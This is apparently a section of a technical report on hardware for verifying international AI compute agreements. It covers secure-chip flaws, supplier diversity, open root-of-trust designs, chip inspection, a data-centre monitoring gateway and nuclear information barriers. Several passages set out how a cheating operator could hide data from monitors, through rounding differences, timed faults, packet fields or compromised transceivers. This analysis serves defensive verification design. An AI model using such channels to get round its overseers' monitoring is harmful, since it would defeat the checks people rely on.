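So either each evaluation had well below a 5% chance of finding the flaw, or the evaluations were not independent. Both are probably true. Nearly all the certificates came from one national scheme, Germany's, and many covered a slightly altered version of a chip that had already passed. Roche believes he was the first to show that this type of calculation could leak a key. Earlier research had considered it safe, so evaluators had little reason to check it. A seventy-eighth certificate for the same family of chips would have added almost nothing, just as a third copy of a device adds almost nothing when a shared cause accounts for most of the risk.

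The laboratories may also have seen less of the code than a buyer would assume. Nemec and colleagues write that Infineon supplied the RSA library without its source code even for certification, but Roche says evaluators have the source code. The two statements may describe different stages, since Infineon certifies its chip first and a card maker then certifies a product built on it.

Svenda (2025), one of ROCA's discoverers, says in his slides *Breaking the Estonian ID* that when his group worked out how a closed device functioned inside, this "typically revealed some weakness". Researchers choose targets that look promising, so this doesn't mean that most secure elements have a serious flaw. But as with Hygon's CSV3, a lack of published flaws may only mean that few outsiders have looked.

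Roche still advises people to keep using a vulnerable YubiKey rather than go without one, since most attackers work remotely and want to steal passwords. In verification, by contrast, the likely attacker is the Prover, which has the device in its own building, may employ a government's best engineers, and gains the most from copying its key. A flaw that needs a few minutes of physical access, though minor for an office worker, could therefore undermine a treaty unless a tamper-resistant enclosure keeps the Prover away from the chip. Moving the keys into a server processor would not remove this problem, because research has found physical weaknesses in the protected-execution features of several makers' server chips.

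Nemec and colleagues recommend having two or more independent implementations make each key. In one method they cite, the card's manufacturer and its holder each make half of an RSA key, and the public key is the product of the two halves. An attacker has to break both halves to forge a signature. If Infineon's library had made one half and unrelated software the other, the card would have been as secure as the unrelated half. The method protects against honest mistakes as well as sabotage, but the two parties have to cooperate before the card's first use, and existing systems would need new procedures.

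### Western suppliers and a Chinese line

Nemec and colleagues describe Infineon as one of the three largest makers of secure chips. Its main rivals include NXP of the Netherlands, the French-Italian company STMicroelectronics and Samsung of South Korea. Published market shares are hard to compare because some count only bank cards and others include phones or TPMs. In the ROCA paper's database of programmable smartcards, 25 cards recorded their chip's maker: 16 had NXP chips, six Infineon, one Samsung, and two came from makers the team didn't identify. This is a convenience sample from 2017, not a measure of market share, but it shows how few chipmakers can supply a long list of card brands.

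Buying from a second chipmaker would have helped against both flaws. The ROCA team found no sign of the weak keys in cards from five other manufacturers, although it warned that a small variation on the same mistake would have escaped its test. In 2021 NinjaLab showed that it could also extract signing keys from an older family of NXP chips, used in Google's Titan login token, with a different attack that needed about ten hours of access to the device. A Verifier with one token from each company would have had two flawed devices, but an attacker would have needed a separate attack for each.

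The Western chips may be growing more alike in their processor cores. Infineon's older security chips used its own 16-bit processors, but its 40-nanometre family uses an Arm core, the SC300, which STMicroelectronics also uses in its ST33 security chips. Neither of Infineon's two flaws was in the core, but an error in the SC300 itself could affect both companies' chips.

Chinese makers of secure elements include Tongxin Microelectronics, CEC Huada and Fudan Microelectronics, while Nationz makes TPMs. Domestic companies supply the chips in Chinese resident identity cards. China's national algorithms include SM2 for signatures, SM3 for fingerprints of data and SM4 for encryption. China's own laboratories and cryptography regulator approve products for government use. A design error in Infineon's RSA code could not appear in a Chinese chip whose makers wrote their own SM2 code.

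The separation is weaker in methods and ideas. SM2 relies on elliptic curves, as does the signature method in which Roche found the 2024 flaw, so a programmer in Beijing could make the same type of mistake as one in Munich, particularly if both had read that the calculation was safe. China is not a party to the international arrangement for recognising Common Criteria certificates, but its national standard for evaluating security products adopts the Common Criteria text. At least one Tongxin chip has also passed a European evaluation. A gap in the shared criteria could therefore persist in both systems even though different people do the testing.

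A Chinese chip running Chinese code and an Infineon chip running Infineon's code are probably as independent as any two secure elements on sale today. The Verifier would have to check what is in each, because a Chinese brand doesn't guarantee a Chinese chip or Chinese code, as the Feitian card shows. Each bloc would also have to accept signatures made with the other's algorithms. Cryptographers have long complained that the United States never properly explained how it generated the constants in its standard elliptic curves, and an American inspector could raise a similar objection to the constants in SM2.

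### OpenTitan and Caliptra

The opposite remedy is for everyone to use one published design. Two projects do this for the root of trust, the part of a system that starts first and is used to verify everything loaded after it. Both release their circuit descriptions and firmware under a licence that lets anybody use them, including companies in China.

| | OpenTitan | Caliptra |
|---|---|---|
| Launched by | Google and partners, 2019 | AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, 2022 |
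| Host | lowRISC, a British non-profit | CHIPS Alliance, part of the Linux Foundation |
| Form | A complete security chip | A block inside a larger chip |
| Processor core | Ibex (RISC-V) | VeeR (RISC-V) |
| Other contents | Cryptographic engines, random-number generator, key storage, alarms that react to an attack | Cryptographic engines, random-number generator, key storage, measurement of firmware |
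| Adoption | Nuvoton makes the chip; Google chose it first for Chromebooks | Its founders' processors and accelerators; AMD planned to start in 2026 |

OpenTitan is a secure element that sits on a circuit board next to the main processor and checks the code that the processor is about to run. Its core runs in lock-step with an identical copy, so a mistake in the core's design would be in both. Nuvoton, a Taiwanese company, makes the first commercial version, and Google announced in early 2025 that production had begun.

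Caliptra would be inside an accelerator or server processor. When the chip powers on, Caliptra's fixed code checks the signature on Caliptra's firmware. Caliptra then takes a cryptographic fingerprint of each later piece of code and signs the results with a key unique to that chip. A Verifier could compare these fingerprints with the ones it expects. The chip's owner can add its own signature to the manufacturer's, so the manufacturer no longer decides alone what runs. A treaty would need to go further, because the owner is the Prover and the Verifier would also want a say.

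A buyer can't easily tell from the outside whether a chip contains Caliptra, and a company that backs the project may take years to ship it. In 2026 a Verifier could order and test an OpenTitan chip, while Caliptra is only beginning to reach products.

Although OpenTitan and Caliptra have different hosts, Caliptra's published code includes blocks from OpenTitan, among them hardware for generating random numbers. If that hardware had a subtle flaw, the keys of both designs could become predictable, as Infineon's keys did. A Verifier who paired OpenTitan with Caliptra for diversity would have to remove that block from one of them.

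### Openness against diversity

The argument for an open design is strongest against flaws like Infineon's in 2017. Researchers without access to the library's code found that flaw by studying the keys it produced. Anyone able to read the code could have noticed that it drew its primes from a restricted set, and might have done so years earlier. Aarne and Petrie, who suggest open designs for flexHEG, add that buyers of commercial chips are poorly equipped to judge security, and that governments or philanthropists could easily increase the open projects' limited resources.

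Openness only helps if competent people read the code. In 2006 a maintainer of Debian, a popular version of Linux, removed a line from its open cryptographic software, which left it able to generate only a small number of different keys. Nobody reported the mistake until 2008. The delay of less than two years was much shorter than five or fourteen, but anyone could have read the code throughout.

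However, everyone who adopts the open design also adopts its flaws. AMD and Nvidia both back Caliptra, so a Verifier who compares signed records from an AMD processor and an Nvidia accelerator may soon be comparing two outputs of the same block. Each company would still have its own keys, which helps against key theft, but β would be one for any flaw in the shared block.

The formula from the first section gives a rough idea of how good an open design would have to be. Two closed chips that each have a 1% chance of a serious flaw and share a tenth of their failures will fail together with a probability of about 0.11%. If both sides use the same open design, a serious flaw affects both, so the design's chance of having one must be below 0.11%, about nine times lower than for each closed chip. A design with many expert readers might achieve this if the closed chips are ordinary products with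 little outside scrutiny. The requirement is much stricter if the closed chips come from suppliers with almost nothing in common, because at β = 0.01 the same pair would fail together with a probability of only 0.02%.

Using OpenTitan in one bloc's device and an unrelated design in the other's would avoid much of the dilemma. The first device would benefit from public scrutiny, and the second would not share OpenTitan's errors. A Verifier who is already buying two devices gains little from making both open if that means using the same design in both.

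A deliberate weakness in a public design is harder to judge, because reviewers can read every line without learning why its author wrote it that way. Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers that the American standards agency NIST published in 2006, used two constants. Whoever chose them could have built in a secret mathematical relationship that would let anyone who knew it predict all later output from a short stretch. Reviewers can't tell from the constants whether anyone knows such a relationship.

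Two Microsoft engineers pointed out this possibility in 2007, a year after publication, so openness exposed the problem quickly. But nobody could prove that the National Security Agency (NSA) held the secret, and suspicion alone did not persuade NIST to withdraw the method. NIST kept it in its standard until 2014, after leaked documents had strengthened suspicions that the NSA had planted the weakness. In the meantime, a large American security company had made the method the default in one of its products.

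DES, the other standard that Aarne and Petrie mention, is a counterexample. The NSA influenced its design in the 1970s, and outsiders suspected that its unexplained tables of numbers hid a weakness. About fifteen years later, academic cryptographers discovered a powerful kind of attack and found that the tables resisted it unusually well. IBM's designers had known about the attack and kept it secret. An odd choice in a public design may therefore make it weaker or stronger, and readers can't tell which without an explanation. Joint design would supply that explanation if each side justified its choices. The designers of a treaty device could also generate constants by a public procedure that leaves them no room to choose.

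### From the published design to the finished chip

Even a perfect open design describes only what a factory was supposed to make. The chip must still be laid out, manufactured and packaged, and someone could alter it at any of these stages. Some parts of a chip are also never made public. OpenTitan, for example, does not publish the analogue parts that supply raw electrical noise for random numbers, which depend on the manufacturer's process.

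Baker and colleagues list the missing step, which they call hardware design attestation, as an open problem. It involves checking that a scan of a finished chip's layout matches the code that describes its design. They also list the development of highly vetted open designs for secure boot, Confidential Computing and tamper protection as an open problem. The two problems are linked because an inspector can't compare a chip with a design that its owner keeps secret.

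A check of this kind would go roughly as follows:

1. The inspectors pick finished chips at random, ideally from machines already in use.
2. They remove the packaging and grind the chip away layer by layer, photographing each layer with an electron microscope.
3. Software recognises the gates and wires in the photographs and rebuilds the circuit.
4. The inspectors compare the rebuilt circuit with the published code.

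The inspection destroys the chip, so it can cover only a sample. The last step is the least developed. Different design programs turn the same code into different arrangements of gates, so the inspectors can't simply compare pictures. They need the manufacturer's layout and a proof that it does what the code describes and contains nothing extra.

In 2022 a team from Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Germany tested how well photographs can reveal differences between a chip and its layout. They compared electron-microscope images of four chips, made on 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes, with layout files into which colleagues had introduced 40 differences. They found 37 and missed three, all in the 28-nanometre chip. The comparison also falsely flagged about 500 of more than 1.5 million standard gates. The team had the correct layout to compare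 against, so the experiment did not test whether a layout matches published code.

These are the four sizes that Infineon has used for its security chips. That is encouraging for inspecting secure elements, which gain little from the latest manufacturing process and, according to Roche, are most often made at 40 nanometres. It is less encouraging for Caliptra, because its backers want to put it inside accelerators made on the most advanced processes, with features much smaller than any the Bochum team examined. An inspector would also need to look beyond the Caliptra block, since an extra wire from elsewhere in the accelerator could bypass it. A separate chip made on an old process is clearly easier to inspect, and an even simpler processor would be easier still.

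Scanning also can't catch everything. Ilhan and colleagues found in their survey that no single check is sufficient, whether during design or manufacture. Considering how different problems would look in a scan helps explain why.

| What went wrong | What a scan would find | What else might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A bought-in block contains a backdoor | A perfect match, because the backdoor is in the design | Reading the block's code, or refusing closed blocks |
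| Someone altered the chemical doping of some transistors | Often a match, because shapes and wires are unchanged | Special microscope techniques and electrical tests |
| Someone swapped the silicon in some packages | A match, if the inspector happens to pick a genuine one | Random sampling from installed machines |
| Reviewers missed an honest mistake | A perfect match | A second, unrelated design |

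An open design helps most with the first of these. It helps with the last only if somebody finds the mistake. For that problem, a different chip from another supplier is more useful than a more careful inspection of the same one. Inspection and diversity therefore protect against different failures, and spending money on one won't replace the other.

Governments face the same problem with their own equipment. On 25 August 2026 the NSA, working with laboratories of the US military's Joint Federated Assurance Center, published two reports on deliberate threats to custom chips during design and manufacture. One report sorts possible compromises into 18 categories, including those involving design software and blocks bought from third parties, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. The other sets out practices for the first of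 three assurance levels, a scale that ExecutiveGov traces to a 2022 report. Reports on the other two levels are to follow. A treaty device would presumably need the highest level.

Rambus, an American company that sells security blocks for chips, says the guidance doesn't replace the Pentagon's existing requirements for trusted microelectronics. Those requirements are designed for a buyer who can choose whom to trust, but a treaty between rivals has to work when each side distrusts the other's suppliers. NIST has also moved towards graded evidence. At its January 2026 workshop on chip security, participants from industry, academia and government asked for common terminology, tiered assurance and ways to make different organisations' trust models work together. The workshop aimed to strengthen the semiconductor supply chain, and none of its priorities provides for evidence that Beijing would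 accept.

Chinese engineers have reason to doubt chip-security advice from the NSA, which is suspected of weakening Dual_EC_DRBG, but the catalogue of threats may still be useful to both sides. If it describes a way of altering a chip, an engineer in Beijing can try it on a test chip and see whether Chinese inspectors notice, without trusting whoever wrote the description.

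## Monitoring equipment: a data-centre gateway with no mutually trusted processor

Inspectors cannot yet prove that a finished chip is free of sabotage, so Cankaya and colleagues designed a monitoring device that does not depend on such proof. Their Secure Gateway Device would sit on the cables between a data centre and the outside world and take a fingerprint of everything that passes. Each side would supply some of the device's processors and use its own computers to check the other side's processors.

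### At the edge of the data centre

Accelerators exchange far too much data for anyone to record it all, but an AI service sends surprisingly little out of the building, because most of it is text. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026), works through the example of a group of 256 Nvidia accelerators worth about $10 million. It writes about 385,000 tokens (fragments of words) a second, and each token travels in a wrapper of about 250 characters:

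385,000 × 250 bytes ≈ 96 megabytes a second, or 0.77 gigabits a second

The cables that connect the same group to other groups for training can carry more than 200,000 gigabits a second. A site with 200,000 accelerators would send out about 600 gigabits a second.

A machine at the front of the data centre decrypts users' messages. The gateway would sit between that machine and the internal network that carries the messages to the accelerators, and answers would pass through the gateway on their way out. If the operator also encrypts its internal traffic, the gateway would fingerprint the encrypted version and the Prover would keep the keys for later use.

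The gateway is meant to keep the Prover from getting the results of a forbidden computation out of the building, but it cannot monitor what the accelerators compute. A trained model would be hard to hide in the traffic because it is large, but a single yes-or-no result from an experiment would be much easier to hide. Cankaya and colleagues leave that problem to other checks.

### How each side watches the other

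Outgoing traffic goes through these steps:

1. A first stage, called the warden, cleans each packet of data. Packets contain technical details that the sender can choose freely, such as port numbers, and a cheat could use the choices to spell out a message. The warden overwrites them with random numbers, then holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes messages hidden in the timing.
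2. A processor that the Verifier trusts turns each group of packets, say 150 of them, into a hash, or cryptographic fingerprint.
3. The hashes leave on a separate fibre, through a small unit that the Prover controls. This unit converts the light to an electrical signal and back, so that the Verifier's processor cannot hide a message in the shape or timing of its pulses.
4. The Prover recomputes each hash from its own copy of the traffic and compares it with the one that went out.

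The Verifier keeps the hashes, and the Prover keeps the traffic.

The Prover sees the outgoing hashes through a passive fibre splitter. Manufacturers make these splitters by fusing two glass fibres side by side and stretching them, so that a fixed share of the light leaks from one into the other. Mylinking's vendor guide *Inline Passive Network Tap* lists split ratios such as 70/30 and 90/10. A splitter has no electronics, so it cannot be programmed, and inspectors from both sides can examine it under a microscope. An optical isolator, which lets light through in only one direction, prevents the Prover from sending anything back along the fibre that carries its copy.

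If one side chose the warden's random numbers, it could also use them to send a message. The two sides' generators therefore commit to their numbers before revealing them, as the chips in Myst do. The device combines the two numbers digit by digit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, so 1011 from the Prover and 0110 from the Verifier give 1101. The result is unpredictable as long as one side drew its number at random.

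| Part | Whose side it is on | What the other side fears | How the other side checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-number generators | One each | Numbers that carry a message | Both commit before either reveals |
| Warden | Neither side has to trust it | Numbers other than the agreed ones | Both know the numbers and watch the output |
| Hash processor | Verifier | Leaks of the Prover's data | The Prover recomputes every hash |
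| Re-timing unit | Prover | Altered or missing hashes | The Verifier compares what went in with what came out |
| Splitters | Neither | Hidden electronics | Both inspect them |

Each side relies on the chip it made, as with the two-bloc security processor. But here the two sides' processors sit in separate boxes connected by optical fibre, and each side makes its own comparison, so an intruder cannot defeat both comparisons by tampering with a single circuit.

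The hash processor is still a weak point for the Verifier. If the Prover has secretly compromised it, it could send hashes of harmless traffic while the real traffic goes past, and the Prover would have no reason to report the mismatch. Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), a working draft that sets the gateway in a larger scheme, proposes building each tap from several very simple devices from separate supply chains. The devices would compute the same hashes and check one another, so the Prover would have to compromise all of them in the same way.

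### 3,200 challenges

Later the Verifier picks hashes at random and asks for the traffic behind them. The Prover has to produce data that yield the same hashes, and a sealed cluster re-runs the work. As with re-running random intervals on the other country's chips, the odds depend only on the fraction p of false records and the number k of challenges:

P(caught) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Cankaya and colleagues set p to 0.1% and k to 3,200. The Prover's chance of escaping detection is then 0.999^3200, or about 4%.

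The size of the data centre does not appear in the formula. Cankaya and colleagues consider a site with 100,000 accelerators that sends 200 million tokens a second, each in its own packet. With 150 packets to a hash, the site would produce about 115 billion hashes a day, and 3,200 daily challenges would test one in 36 million. Over a year, the Verifier would make 1.17 million challenges, enough for a 95% chance of catching a Prover who falsified 2.6 records in a million.

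The formula assumes that cheating produces a false record and that any check of that record finds it false. A secret computation whose results never cross the gateway has no record to sample, so the Verifier would need compute accounting to find it.

In the worst case, with one token per packet, the Prover would have to store 1,260 petabytes of evidence a year. At €500 for a 28-terabyte disk, that would cost about €22.5 million, which the paper puts at under 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

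Hashes can also reveal the data they were computed from. A model chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 200,000, so if each packet held one token and had its own hash, the Verifier could compute all 200,000 possible hashes in advance and look up the token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a single specialised chip could guess a meaningful sequence of up to about seven tokens within a month. They recommend at least ten tokens per packet, or one hash for every hundred packets.

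### The case against a shared chip

In his overview, Cankaya recommends that the field give much lower priority to developing general-purpose processors and AI accelerators that two rival states could both trust. He points out that arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides would trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

His alternative is for each side to trust only its own processors, with splitters and one-way links controlling what passes between them. The sealed cluster would work like this:

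1. The cluster contains at least three small computers, which the Prover, the Verifier and a third party trust respectively. They have different hardware, software and supply chains.
2. Splitters feed every input to all three.
3. Each computer checks that the data match the hashes, re-runs the work and applies the treaty's rules.
4. The cluster compares the three results and releases a short verdict only if they agree. Both sides receive a copy.

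Even a computer that one side trusts is hard to secure if it has to run a large AI model. Cankaya therefore splits it in two. A minimal chip, which he calls the instructor, holds the Prover's claimed answer. An ordinary accelerator does the heavy calculation without seeing that answer, so a sabotaged one could not simply repeat it. The instructor then compares the accelerator's result with the claimed answer. This lets each side use fast commercial chips that it does not fully trust, but the chips whose results are compared still have to round in the same way, which is already difficult between Nvidia and Huawei.

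Cankaya wants independently sourced parts and as little common code as possible, to keep the computers from sharing flaws. The third computer is the hardest to find, because few countries outside the two blocs could supply a complete and unrelated set of hardware.

In the strongest objection among the comments on the overview, one reader argued that exact repetition would require operators to freeze every program and library, and that serious work would move to computers outside the scheme. Cankaya replied that common software for running finished models already gives repeatable results on fixed hardware. The reader accepted this for running models but not for training. Cankaya thinks verification should probably start with running models and rely on audits of finished models until training can be checked.

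His argument is persuasive for accelerators, whose designs are secret and enormous. It is weaker for a chip that only computes hashes, since inspectors could examine a sample of such chips thoroughly if the makers used an old manufacturing process. The two approaches are also compatible, as Cankaya and colleagues say that openly designed parts could add another layer of defence, although their gateway does not need them.

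### Who makes the parts

The gateway needs no mutually trusted processor, but it still depends on suppliers. Public market-share data for this equipment are incomplete, and some of the figures below are several years old.

| Part | Main makers | Market position | US without China? | China without the US? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical transceivers | InnoLight, Eoptolink, Accelink, Huawei (China); Coherent, Cisco (US) | Seven of the top ten were Chinese in 2023 | Yes, from fewer suppliers | Yes at lower speeds |
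| Switch chips | Broadcom, Marvell, Nvidia, Cisco (US); Huawei, Centec (China) | Sales in China in 2020: Broadcom 62%, Marvell 20%, Centec under 2% | Yes | Yes, with less choice |
| Programmable logic chips | AMD, Altera, Lattice, Microchip (US); Fudan Microelectronics, Pango, Anlogic, Gowin (China) | AMD about half and Altera about 30%, by common estimates | Yes | Yes for small and mid-sized chips |
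| Fibre splitters | Corning (US); many Chinese firms | No reliable shares | Yes | Yes |
| Power meters | Schneider (France), Siemens (Germany), ABB (Switzerland); Acrel, Chint (China) | No comparable shares | Yes | Yes |
| Cameras | Hikvision, Dahua (China); Axis (Sweden), Hanwha (South Korea), Motorola Solutions (US) | Hikvision first, Dahua second | Yes | Yes |

China's lead is clearest in transceivers, the plug-in modules that turn light into electrical signals and back. The market-research company LightCounting ranked InnoLight, from Suzhou, first worldwide for 2023. InnoLight and its rival Eoptolink earn most of their revenue outside China, and their customers include Nvidia and the big American cloud companies, so Chinese modules already carry data inside American AI data centres. In late 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had told Congress that both companies belonged on its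 list of firms that help the Chinese military. The list restricts what the Pentagon buys but does not stop private operators from using the modules.

A transceiver matters to a Verifier because it receives every bit before the hash processor does. If an American Verifier's tap in a Chinese data centre used a Chinese transceiver that Beijing had tampered with, the transceiver could pass harmless data to the hash processor while the real traffic continued to its destination. The Prover would have matching harmless records ready for any challenge. The Verifier would therefore need a transceiver from a supplier it trusts. Coherent is an obvious candidate, although it has made some of its transceivers in China.

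China has the opposite problem. Its companies assemble the modules, but the fastest ones need a signal-processing chip, and the American companies Broadcom and Marvell make most of those. Cankaya says even a single government needs years to vet this kind of chip. However, Cankaya and colleagues note that links at the edge of a data centre typically run at 100 gigabits a second, and older modules at that speed work without one. A slower tap could therefore be easier to source independently, and possibly easier to trust.

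Programmable logic chips (FPGAs) would do the hashing. The buyer configures their circuits after manufacture, so a saboteur in the factory cannot easily predict which part of the chip will do what. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that twelve copies of a hashing circuit would handle about 410 gigabits a second and fill 13% of an AMD chip that costs about $4,000. They base the speed of each circuit on an older 28-nanometre chip. Chinese companies sell FPGAs of that generation, so China could make this part of the tap without American chips or the newest factories. However, the software that configures an FPGA usually comes from the chip's maker and, like other design software, could introduce an error or a backdoor.

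As with login tokens, buying different brands does not guarantee different chips. Cankaya's research note on taps lists products from Arista, LDA, Napatech and Neox, and a secure network card, approved for NATO secrets, from the German company Infodas. Many products of this kind use FPGAs from AMD or Altera, so a Verifier who bought a Danish tap and an American one could have the same chip in both.

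The most advanced warden so far, which Xing and colleagues at Rice University built in 2020, ran on a reprogrammed Intel switch chip from a family that Intel has since stopped developing. Future wardens may not need switch chips. Cankaya wants one built from FPGA circuits, which would give the two sides more control over its design, but nobody had built one when he wrote the overview.

The simplest equipment is the easiest to duplicate. Both countries can make splitters, and Crook and Carpenter's *Monitoring 400Gb/s transceivers using EDGE™ TAP modules* describes modules that Corning, the American glass company, has tested for 400-gigabit links. American law has barred federal agencies from buying Hikvision and Dahua cameras since 2019, but many other brands are available. The two sides could each point their own camera at the same door, and a mismatch between the recordings would show that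 something was wrong. Both cameras might contain an image sensor from Sony, the largest maker, but a Prover would find it hard to use a shared sensor to hide a person walking past.

### What it costs and what engineers have built

Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, because he expects governments and companies to resist anything more expensive. He also wants to install it on existing machines within weeks or months, which rules out waiting for a new kind of chip.

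The gateway meets the cost target easily. For the site with 200,000 accelerators, Cankaya assumes a hundred times more traffic than he expects and arrives at

150 FPGAs × $5,000 + 300 transceivers × $450 = $885,000

He compares this with the cost of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about $9.3 billion, and gets roughly 0.01%. Diversity is affordable at that price, since three complete sets of these parts from three supply chains would cost about $2.7 million, or 0.03% of the cost of the data centre. The estimate leaves out the cost of the engineers needed to design and test each version.

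Taps on the links between accelerators would cost more. Cankaya estimates 0.2–1.5% of the data centre's cost for tapping the optical links, and he would record only random samples of the traffic. Splitters do not work on the copper cables inside a rack such as Nvidia's NVL72. Tapping those cables would require a modified switch chip or signal repeater, and so help from its manufacturer. The Verifier would then depend on a single supplier again, often the one whose accelerators it is checking.

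Development should also be cheap. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with the parts costing less than the team's time. The demonstration would need only one server running a model, one gateway and one checking server. The group's own work has not reached that stage, and a simulation of the warden handled 39 megabits a second, about 1/2,600 of the speed of a single 100-gigabit link. Others have built wardens and taps that run at full speed. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, uses 60 of Arista's FPGA devices to capture and time-stamp its traffic.

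In 2026 several groups were building parts of such a system:

- Amodo, a hardware engineering company, was creating a pilot with network taps and recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 accelerators, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. It was also working on packet hashing, power analysis and ways to prove that a machine's memory is empty.
- Lucid Computing, a start-up, was running a test site with Nvidia H100 servers. A government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures.
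- *Fides* is an open-source test version of a tap that hashes packets. Its developers relay a progress report in which Amodo graded the engineering work needed for taps and recomputation. Four strands were active, six had not started and seven were behind schedule.

The prototypes' designers still have many details to settle, including what to hash. Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* lists options from the entire packet to the message inside it. Hashing the entire packet is simpler, but the Prover would have to store routing details that operators normally throw away, or later hashes would not match. Cankaya and colleagues therefore hash only the contents. Their device has to find where the contents begin, which needs more circuitry and so gives an attacker more to exploit.

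### Guards, rounding errors and deliberate faults

The design assumes that traffic has no other way out of the building. A Prover who owns the site could try to send data out by radio, power line or hidden cable. The overview therefore requires physical security, with controlled entry, sensors for stray signals and random inspections. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* estimates that the parts for such protection would cost less than 1% as much as the monitored cluster. These measures do not cover data centres that the Verifier does not know about.

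The largest known leak runs through the gateway itself. A Prover can hide data in the small differences that the Verifier has to tolerate when it re-runs a model. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the room for hiding at about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 accelerators that each write 2,000 tokens a second, that makes

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

At that rate the Prover could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes that every accelerator is busy and the Prover controls every answer, but it is enough to defeat the gateway's main purpose. The remedy is for the Verifier to repeat the work exactly, which may require the same type of accelerator as the Prover's. Re-running the work on the rival's chips would add diversity but would also widen the tolerance and so increase the leak.

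Hardware failures can also be used to send information. Cankaya and colleagues infer from Meta's published figures that 200,000 accelerators would suffer about 96 failures a day. A Prover who chose when each answer broke off could send about 13 bits per failure, or roughly 1,000 bits a day, which is negligible compared with the leak through rounding. This channel matters more in the sealed cluster, where the Verifier's computer handles the Prover's secrets and can send one bit by deliberately giving a wrong answer. Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on such faults that would trigger an investigation if exceeded.

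Faults can also stop the work, because the warden sits on the only route in and out. Cankaya estimates that one group of 256 accelerators can earn $100,000 a day. A stoppage of the whole site, about 780 groups, would therefore cost around $78 million a day, nearly ninety times the price of the gateway's parts. The operator could add a bypass that opens when the warden fails, but a Prover could then cause a failure to use the bypass. A spare warden from another supplier would be safer, as long as the same fault did not stop both.

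A mismatch does not show whether its cause was sabotage, a software bug or a stray particle that flipped a bit. If the Verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, false alarms could wreck the agreement, but if it ignores mismatches, cheating can go unnoticed. Cankaya leaves the procedure for telling the causes apart to future work, and proposes extensive testing beforehand to find out which errors occur in honest use.

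## A 1970s processor for checking warheads

Most of the three decades of research that Cankaya cites as evidence against a jointly trusted chip went into the information barrier, a radiation detector attached to a computer that displays only a pass or a fail. The gamma rays from a nuclear warhead depend on its materials and how they are arranged, so the full reading would reveal secrets of the design.

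Arms controllers call the Prover the host and the Verifier the inspector. The host has to be sure that the instrument leaks nothing, even when it malfunctions. The inspector has to be sure that the result is true and that no hidden switch makes the instrument pass a fake. Measures that reassure one side tend to worry the other. For example, the inspector would like to take the instrument apart after a measurement, but by then it may contain secrets. The host would generally refuse, according to a Princeton paper in INMM's workshop proceedings *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014). A hidden circuit could therefore switch on only during the measurement, and the inspector would have no chance to look for it afterwards.

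In Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads*, Alexander Glaser of Princeton University recalls when Russian inspectors visited the United States in the early 2000s. Their hosts showed them a detector's green light as proof that some weapon components were real. One inspector said the test proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery.

### Eight prototypes, few processor families

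Kütt and Glaser concluded in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019) that after about thirty years of research, no information barrier had satisfied both a host and an inspector. They compared eight prototypes, the last two from their own group.

| System | Processor | Family | Operating software |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIVET | Intel 186, plus programmable logic | x86 | Custom |
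| AMS/IB | Intel 386SX and 486DX | x86 | ROM-DOS 6.22, Windows |
| NG-AMS | x86 computer, with an 8051 chip for the barrier | x86 and 8051 | Windows XP, custom |
| TRIS | 586 | x86 | ROM-DOS 6.22 |
| NG-TRIS | AMD 586, plus programmable logic | x86 | ROM-DOS 6.22 |
| UKNI | Atmel ATmega2560 | AVR | Custom |
| IBX | Xilinx Zynq-7010 | Arm | Linux |
| IBX II | MOS 6502 | 6502 | Apple IIe's built-in software |

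Five of the eight used x86 processors, and three of those five also shared an operating system. American researchers built AMS/IB to support the Trilateral Initiative, a joint project of the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Russia's instrument for the initiative, AVNG, is not in the table, but it used the same kind of computer. *AVNG System Software* (Modenov, Bulatov et al., 2005) describes two industrial IBM-PC machines with expansion boards from Advantech, a Taiwanese company. The UK–Norway Initiative (UKNI in the table) published its software and circuit diagrams, but it used an ordinary commercial processor.

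In *Trusted Processor*, Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues (2007) at a Russian weapons laboratory recommended buying commercial parts on the open market from different makers as a safeguard. They acknowledged that any chip might still contain a "shadow processor" able to change the result, so they also wanted a shielded box to block any signal meant to activate it.

Later work has not changed Kütt and Glaser's judgement. In *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020) mention one American barrier that the host approved for use on a classified object in front of Russian visitors, who had no way to check the barrier. In *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) say the inspector's side of the problem is unsolved. Engineers at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, want the host to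 supply the hardware and the inspector to supply the code that runs on it. But in *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, Brotz, Polack and colleagues (2024) still describe trust as a major challenge. According to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026), no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantlement of warheads under an agreement with another state.

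### An Apple IIe with two extra cards

Kütt and Glaser's own device, IBX II, is an Apple IIe home computer from the early 1980s. Its MOS 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors and runs at 1 MHz. The device compares an object with a template, which is a reading from a warhead that both sides accept as real, perhaps one that inspectors picked at random from a missile. A measurement has five steps:

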